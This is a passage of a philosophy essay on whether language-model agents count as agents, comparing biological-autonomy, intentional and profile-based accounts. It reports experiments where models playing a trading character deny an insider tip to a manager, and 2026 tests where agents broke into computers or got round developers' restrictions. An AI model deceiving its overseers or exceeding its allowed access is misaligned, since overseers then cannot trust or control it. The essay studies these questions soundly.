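The Roomba's charge does reasonably well on the first and third tests, since losing it stops the machine. It does badly on the other two if it only sends the Roomba back to the dock by a fixed rule. The simulated energy that affects only a reward fails the first test. A robot might pass all four if low charge slowed its movements, narrowed what it sensed and made it avoid unfamiliar rooms, and if it learned from its own breakdowns how much charge to keep in reserve. Yin and Wu would then credit it with a *functional* concern, but they leave open whether it would feel anything.

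They also separate three claims that the word "agent" tends to merge. A system has *agentic functionality* if it coordinates sensing and action by itself in relation to internal variables or goals. It has *agency-like organisation* if it also maintains itself, has norms and has developed through its own interactions. *Genuine agency*, in the tradition they follow, requires a first-person point of view. They think artificial systems can demonstrate the first two. They acknowledge that other theorists, including Barandiaran and his colleagues, attribute genuine agency to simple living things without requiring subjectivity.

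Yin and Wu recommend that researchers in artificial life, who try to build lifelike systems, design a whole history of interaction along with an objective. In one experiment they propose, two animals receive the same events at the same times, but the events depend on only one animal's actions. A similar experiment would work with two copies of the same robot. The copies should end up with different habits if concerns develop through interaction, but not if only the events matter.

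These four tests are better than asking whether a designer was involved, because a machine could fail them for reasons an engineer could find and fix. They don't answer the objection about borrowed goals, since a designer could build a robot to pass all four.

### The model, the character and the program

Agents built on language models have almost none of this. Most have no body to look after, and people usually tell them what to do. They are, however, competent at a very wide range of tasks. Before asking whether they are agents, one has to decide which thing the question is about.

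The *model* is a very large set of numbers fixed by training. It extends a text by one word or part of a word at a time, and each addition depends only on the text so far and on chance. Anything that distinguishes one conversation from another therefore has to be in the text, so the model cannot keep a secret choice in mind as a person can. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this with a guessing game. He gave two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had produced the same text at that point, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When he wrote a secret choice into the text beforehand, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

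The *character* is whoever the text presents as speaking or acting, such as a helpful assistant or a trader called Alpha. Text that the model writes for a character can have effects outside the text. If the model writes an order to buy shares for Alpha, and the order goes to a real exchange, somebody ends up owning the shares. In this respect the model differs from a novelist, who steals nothing by writing a thief's thoughts, though one might otherwise compare the two.

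The surrounding program sends the order. It passes the model's output to tools, returns the results, stores notes in memory and calls the model again until it meets a stopping condition. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* argues that, unlike older software, this combination can take a goal in ordinary language and *generate* a course of action that no one has written down. A program that keeps a group of servers in a specified state may work unattended for years, but it *executes* a policy that a developer wrote in advance. The difference is one of degree, since the model is itself a fixed function once training ends. A chess program also produces plans that no one wrote down, but only for positions on a board whose rules its programmers supplied.

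In "Research acceleration", OpenAI reported from its own measurements that by September 2026 its systems could complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people still setting the research priorities. In several tests during 2026, agents built on language models broke into computers or got round their developers' restrictions while pursuing tasks that people had assigned. These episodes show that a system can find its own means to an assigned end, including means that its developers would have forbidden. Since the assigned task is enough to explain the behaviour, they don't show that the system had an end of its own.

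It matters what we count as the agent, because one language model may be running in thousands of conversations at once, drafting a prosecutor's speech in one and the defence's reply in another. If the model is the agent, it is pursuing thousands of conflicting goals. If each running program is an agent, there are thousands of agents, most of which last a few minutes. The philosopher Christian List prefers something like the second answer. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025), he says that free will would belong to the whole choice-making system rather than the computer that runs it, just as we attribute free will to a person rather than to her brain.

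### Do language models have stable preferences?

Even if people assign the tasks, training may have left a model with preferences of its own. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for them in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote descriptions of hundreds of possible outcomes, showed models two at a time and asked which they would prefer, repeating each question with the options in the opposite order. They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

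P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if a model chooses x 69 per cent of the time, the gap in average utility is half as large as the combined spread.

Fitted utility functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions instead of offering two options, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some fitted values were alarming, such as those implying that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

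The researchers fixed the outcomes beforehand, and the utility function predicted answers that they had not used to fit it. The result therefore withstands the objection that a utility function can fit any behaviour if it is complicated enough. By Dennett's standard, the researchers had found a real pattern, but this does not establish whether the pattern reflects the model's general dispositions or only how it responds to one kind of question.

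Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell investigated this in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which tested claims that language models share the values of particular cultures. Small changes in the format of the questions often changed the results. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others, and telling a model to answer as a member of a culture had erratic effects. The paper also re-examined the trade between lives, where Mazeika and colleagues had required a choice between two options. When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, it largely did so, and most of the apparent ranking of nationalities disappeared.

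The two results are compatible. A model that must choose may consistently favour one option, and the fitted function expresses that tendency as a number. But if the tendency disappears when the model may decline to choose, it is weak evidence of what the model wants. Kahneman and Tversky found that people are inconsistent in similar ways, so sensitivity to wording does not by itself show that a system has no preferences. However, a person's more important preferences usually stay the same when the question changes. Most parents, for example, would still prefer their child's safety if a survey added a third option.

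Shkolnikov's later experiments also found an effect whose size depended on the wording of the question. He told each model that it was Alpha, a trading system that had bought shares after receiving an inside tip, and measured how strongly it favoured denying the tip to Alpha's manager. The preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager did not know about the tip than when he did. So the models were sensitive to whether a false report could mislead its reader. But the effect was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when Shkolnikov phrased the question positively, and only 8 points and 1 point when he phrased it negatively.

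Shkolnikov also tested whose objective was influencing the answers. Telling the model that Alpha's objective was to maximise quarterly returns made it more likely to favour denial when denial protected Alpha's gains, by 12 percentage points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen on positively worded questions. A model pursuing returns should have become less likely to favour denial when denial lost the gains, but the instruction made it more likely then too, by 3 and 4 points. The instruction seems to have made the model act like a secretive trader more than it made the model pursue profit. In another version, Shkolnikov told the model that Alpha was fictional and that he would score the model separately. The model's score then affected the answers more (by about 6 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen) than Alpha's gains did (about 1 and 3). He treats both comparisons as exploratory, partly because the models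 did not reliably keep track of what Alpha stood to gain or lose, but the results suggest that a character's stated goal is a poor guide to what influences the model's answers.

A system might pursue goals well without preferring any of them outside the task. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how much of its ability a model applies to a goal it is given. Their tasks involved measuring blocks and building towers. They tested each part of a task separately and used the results to predict how well the model should do on the whole task. If a random builder would average 10 centimetres, and a model's results on the parts predict 20, a tower of 17 means that the model has used 70 per cent of the advantage its abilities give it. Most of the models fell short of what they could have done. The shortfall was fairly consistent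 across tasks, and prompts urging them to try harder had only a moderate effect.

Unlike most benchmarks, this measure separates failing to pursue a goal from being unable to reach it. It also shows that capable models of early 2025 were not relentless optimisers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those scores are weak evidence about a system of late 2026. The measure was also not meant to show whose goals the models were pursuing, because the researchers supplied the tower-building tasks.

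### Verdicts on language-model agents

List makes the most careful case for counting some AI systems as agents. For him, an intentional agent acts on states such as beliefs and desires in pursuit of goals. He treats being predictable in these terms as evidence of agency, just as successful explanations in terms of gravity are evidence that gravity exists, whereas Dennett thinks such predictability is all there is to agency. List considers the objection that a language model may have no stable beliefs because it gives inconsistent answers to different people. Drawing on work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, he replies that a system trained only to predict text may still develop states that work as beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. Whether a system has done so is largely a question for experiment, and List does not claim to settle it for any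 current system.

He also proposes a test of control. A state such as an intention controls an action if the action would not have happened without it, but would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. By this standard, Alpha's profit objective did not control the answers in Shkolnikov's experiment, since its effect persisted when denial no longer served profit. The manager's knowledge did make a difference. List's conditions therefore give mixed results on a real model, which is a strength, because a test that every fluent system passed would be of little use.

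Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros reached the opposite conclusion in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They applied the three conditions that Barandiaran had proposed in 2009 and found that a language model does not produce itself, does not generate its own norms, and is only partly the source of its interactions. They describe ChatGPT as a library that talks. Their point about the third condition is weaker now, because a program that calls a model repeatedly can keep up an activity for days without a new prompt. The other two points still stand, because even successful work on a research task does not help to rebuild the computers that the model runs on.

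Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI has even basic agency, which they attribute to bacteria. They argue that AI systems work within pre-programmed objectives and that language models do not learn from experience in real time. The second point is true of a model whose training has ended, but less true of a system that keeps notes. They also compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, with values that others imposed and that they lack the means to question. This comparison supports their claim that AI systems lack autonomy, in the sense of self-government, but not their claim that these systems lack basic agency, since people who have internalised an oppressor's values still act.

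Our impressions do little to help us decide between these verdicts. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, points out that until recently every fluent and responsive speaker anyone had met was a living body, so human minds came to treat fluency as a sign of an agent. She thinks the habit persists even in people who know what a chatbot is. In her view, language models are highly intelligent but generate no goals, while the worm *C. elegans* generates goals with hardly any intelligence. If she is right, an assistant that sounds as though it wants to help gives us only very weak evidence that it is an agent, although List's argument relies on explaining what a system does, not on how it sounds.

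Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. He says that even a bacterium or a Venus flytrap has agency, because its behaviour depends on biological objectives and on a persistent internal state that its surroundings do not fully determine. A language model's responses follow from its training and its input, with some randomness in the sampling. Prompts or training data could have supplied any objective it appears to have, so in his view no experiment so far has established that a deceptive objective was the model's own. He suggests that an artificial system may need to learn through contact with the physical world to be an agent, though he allows that this might not be enough.

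The argument is sound as a warning about experiments on deception, but it sets a standard that may be impossible to meet. A bacterium's behaviour follows from its ancestry and its past and present surroundings, and nobody concludes that its objectives belong to something else. The requirement of a persistent state is more useful, because nothing in a model changes between calls, whereas notes the complete system wrote last week can alter what it does today. Shkolnikov treats the surrounding program as a confounding influence, and proposes to remove it and see whether the model carries on with its task. That is a fair test of the model, but if the candidate agent is the whole system, removing the program that holds its memory is more like damaging a person's brain than taking away her instructions.

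## One concept of agency or several

List thinks that AI systems can be agents, and Barandiaran denies that current ones are, but they would agree on most of the facts about any particular machine. Without using the word "agent", both could say that AlphaZero finds strong moves and that it does not build or repair its own hardware. To that extent, they are using one word for two things. In May 2026, philosophers and AI researchers met at a symposium to discuss whether they meant the same thing by "agency". Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports that Barandiaran suggested describing current AI as intelligence without agency.

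Some of the disagreement would remain even if nobody used the word "agent". Jaeger's claim that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms work out what is relevant is true or false however "agent" is defined, and so is the claim that a language model has states that work as beliefs. People would also still disagree about whether a machine with nothing at stake can succeed or fail.

### Four concepts and two motives

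In 2023 the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguished four concepts of an agent:

- A *minimal agent* does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. Following Dretske, Okasha puts the difference in whether the immediate cause is inside the system. A beating heart qualifies, but a species going extinct does not, because extinction is only something that happens to it.
- An *intelligent agent*, the concept used in AI, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response.
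- A *rational agent*, in the economists' sense, makes choices that are consistent enough to fit a utility function, whatever goes on inside it.
- An *intentional agent*, the usual concept in the philosophy of action, does things because of its beliefs, desires and intentions.

A rock rolling downhill is not an agent in any of these senses, since gravity moves it and it makes no choices. A thermostat and a bacterium are both minimal and intelligent agents. Okasha is sure that the bacterium is not an intentional agent, because the right explanation of its swimming does not mention psychology. It is less clear whether it is a rational agent, since he confidently attributes choice only to organisms with nervous systems. AlphaZero is an intelligent agent and the closest of the six cases to a rational one. Humans are intentional agents but, as the Allais bets show, only roughly rational ones.

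A language-model agent is an intelligent agent, and its choices are consistent in some settings but not in others. It is much harder to say whether it is also an intentional agent. List thinks researchers could find beliefs in such a system through experiments. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher who spoke at the symposium, said that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in text.

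Okasha's scheme groups the thermostat with the bacterium, the result that theorists of biological autonomy most want to avoid. He explains this by separating two motives for calling organisms agents. Some biologists think that organisms really are agents, and that this distinguishes them from other biological things, such as tissues and ecosystems. Others only find it helpful to treat organisms *as if* they were agents. When a rat kills a malformed pup, for example, a biologist may say that the rat knows the pup won't survive and doesn't want to waste food on it, without believing that the rat thinks this. The biologist Alan Grafen similarly compares an organism to an agent that chooses its traits to maximise its fitness.

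Treating organisms as if they were agents requires the intentional or the rational concept. The intelligent concept comes closest to fitting the claim that organisms really are agents, but it also covers thermostats, the immune system and the parts of cells. Okasha concludes that none of his four concepts captures what is distinctive about organisms, because they leave out autonomy. The claim that organisms really are agents therefore relies on a fifth concept. Even if natural selection makes organisms behave like maximisers, which would support the as-if claim, it does not follow that they are agents in Barandiaran's sense.

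### Profiles instead of verdicts

Some philosophers have given up looking for a single yes-or-no condition for agency and instead describe how much each system has of several capacities. Chai and Railton list seven: representation, goal-directedness, attaching expected values to possible actions, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook collected properties that writers in several disciplines connect with agency and merged those that overlap, which left autonomy, goal-directedness, reflection on one's own goals, coordination between parts, embodiment, flexibility, learning and coordination over time. Dung's list, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, is the shortest of the three, with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning, and intentionality (acting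 for reasons).

All three lists include goal-directedness, autonomy and some form of planning, but they differ on the rest. Chai and Railton count learning separately, whereas Dung, like Russell and Norvig, includes it in autonomy. Only Crook lists embodiment. Dung treats reflection on one's reasons as part of the highest grade of agency, while Chai and Railton add it to their basic seven only for more sophisticated agents.

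Dung also gives a rule for comparing systems. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the levels of systems A and B on dimension i, then A has more agency than B when

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one i

If each of two systems scores higher than the other on some dimension, neither has more agency overall. The table below uses Dung's dimensions. An asterisk marks his judgements, and the other entries apply his definitions to cases he does not score.

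| Dimension | Bacterium | Game-playing program | Language-model agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | At least minimal* | At least minimal* | At least minimal | High* |
| Autonomy | At least minimal* | At least minimal* | Some, once someone starts it | High* |
| Efficacy | At least minimal* | Low, in a virtual world* | Low if supervised, higher if not | High* |
| Planning | None | Some* | Considerable | High* |
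| Intentionality | None | Probably none | Disputed | High* |

The program ranks above the bacterium on planning but may rank below it on efficacy. If it does, neither has more agency than the other. Dung attributes no autonomy or efficacy to a bare language model, because it runs only when prompted and produces only text. Adding tools and a loop that keeps calling the model raises both.

These are rough judgements. Crook calls his own chart, which compares an AI system with a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot, "purely illustrative". But researchers can test some of the dimensions. Dung distinguishes a system that acts on the value of an outcome from one that has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded. To tell them apart, psychologists can teach a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unattractive. If the rat presses less before it can learn that pressing now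 brings something unpleasant, the food's value must have been guiding it.

### The difference a profile can miss

A theorist of biological autonomy can object that this detail misses the only difference that matters, which is that a bacterium has a norm of its own and a chess program does not, and that no amount of planning can make up for the lack. On this view, a system either has such a norm or doesn't, so a list of degrees is the wrong way to represent it. Only the hungry mouse will starve without food, yet it and the clockwork mouse could have the same profile on Dung's five dimensions.

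Dung's account has this consequence, partly by design. He wants a theory of agency to be *origin-neutral*, so that a system can qualify whether it evolved or was built. He also wants it to allow for agents made of different materials, since otherwise a machine that functioned exactly like a human would not be an agent. But these requirements do not answer the objection, because Barandiaran's conditions already meet them. Those conditions concern how a system is organised now, so a bacterium assembled by chemists would satisfy them as well as any other bacterium.

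A better reply is to add self-maintenance as a separate dimension. Crook partly accounts for it, since he marks a recommender system down for not maintaining the physical conditions for its own existence. However, he includes this under embodiment, along with having a body that can move. An industrial robot has such a body but does nothing to keep itself in existence, so a single score for embodiment could hide the difference. Self-maintenance also seems to come in degrees. The protocell that pumps out salt does more to maintain itself than the one that only makes membrane, and a robot might pass some of Yin and Wu's tests for a concern and fail others.

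The objector can accept that there are degrees above zero and still insist that a system at zero is not an agent. Dung can hardly reject this kind of condition, because he holds that a system with no goal-directedness cannot score above zero on any other dimension. On his view, a robot that moved entirely at random would not be an agent even if it needed no help. The remaining disagreement, which a profile cannot settle, is about whether self-maintenance is a similar requirement or only one more way in which systems differ.

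### Is agency a natural kind?

One way to settle whether there is one concept of agency or several would be to discover what underlying property agents share. Chemists discovered that gold is the element with 79 protons, so a metal without them is not gold, however much it looks like it. Philosophers call such a category a *natural kind*. "Weed" is different because it groups plants by whether gardeners dislike them, so no discovery about a dandelion's cells could show that it had never been a weed.

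One argument that agency is more like "weed" is based on Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. Parfit held that once we know all the facts about how a person's body and memories continue, there is no further fact about whether she is the same person. Similarly, once we know how a system maintains its boundary, models itself and selects its actions, there may be no further fact about whether it is an agent. People who assume there is a further fact may also take a perfect utility maximiser as the model of a real agent and treat humans as defective versions of it. They may then expect advanced AI to become more like that maximiser, even though no theorem shows that it must.

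Chai and Railton offer a middle position. They call their seven capacities a *functional kind* because the capacities work together. A system that expects a result and acts can compare the result with what it expected, learn from the difference and plan better next time. This would help explain why evolution produced the capacities together, and it makes agency more than a convenient label. But it does not give agency a hidden essence like gold's, and AI is separating capacities that used to go together. Crook's example, a system that recommends videos, is good at pursuing its goal and fairly good at learning, but it has no body to look after and does nothing until a user prompts it.

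If agency is a cluster like this, we are unlikely to discover anything by asking whether such a system is *really* an agent. Theorists of autonomy could still be right that self-maintenance marks a real division in nature, but they would need a further argument to show that "agent" is the right name for the things on one side of it.

### What depends on the choice

*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* proposes that AI researchers should use "agent" more narrowly, for systems that things can be "up to" in the philosophers' sense. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* allows that different fields may need different concepts of agency. The second view seems more sensible, since people want the concept for different purposes. Dominic Martin, an ethicist at the symposium, recommended starting with the practical question, such as who is responsible,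 instead of asking whether AI systems are conscious.

The origin of a goal usually matters less for predicting a system's behaviour than how well the system pursues it. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether the goal was its own or its user's. Dung thinks goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning all affect how likely an AI system is to seek power, but he leaves the effect of intentionality open. A system that reflects on its goals might be harder to control, or it might be less inclined to seek power.

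Regulators need still other distinctions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes systems by, among other things, the complexity of their goals and the generality of their abilities. Setting a country's interest rate is a more complex goal than turning off a light, and regulators have good reason to care about that difference, although a person turning off a light is acting just as much as a central banker. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) looks at how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues its goals. A machine's own norms become relevant to prediction if its needs can conflict with its task, because a robot protecting its battery may abandon an errand.

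Responsibility requires more than acting on one's own behalf. A bacterium does that, but nobody blames it for an infection. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher, told the symposium that minimal agency needs only goal-directed, adaptive behaviour, while rational agency also requires the ability to revise one's beliefs and desires in the light of reasons. (His "rational agency" is much more demanding than the economists'.) He connects responsibility more closely with the higher levels of agency. The ethicist Alexis Morin-Martel emphasised *answerability*, which means being able to explain oneself, apologise and be held to account. He also warned that as machines get better at imitating this, people may start to suspect one another of being machines and stop treating real people as answerable.

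Chai and Railton point out that the law holds corporations accountable even though they have no unified mind. A court can fine a company or break it up, and they think the law could treat AI agents in much the same way. But a fine works on a company because its owners and managers don't want to lose money. A language-model agent with nothing to lose would have no such reason to change its behaviour, so the penalty would have to fall on the people who built or deployed it. The biological side's question about what is at stake for a system therefore matters for responsibility too, even though a metabolism is not enough for responsibility and, judging by corporations, not necessary for it.

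Whether a system's interests count morally is a further question. On the dominant view, which Singer shares, they count only if the system can feel. If so, neither AlphaZero's skill nor a bacterium's self-maintenance gives it a moral claim on us. Dung reports growing sympathy for the view that some form of agency is enough without feeling, though he does not commit himself to it. He argues that minimal goal-directedness would not be enough, because a system can have goals that do not matter to it in a morally relevant way. Destroying a system that can plan might be worse, since its long-term goals would go unfulfilled, but only if those goals mattered morally. He considers the suggestion that goals start to matter when the system can reflect on them and endorse them. A bacterium will never meet that condition, but a machine might one day do so even without a metabolism.
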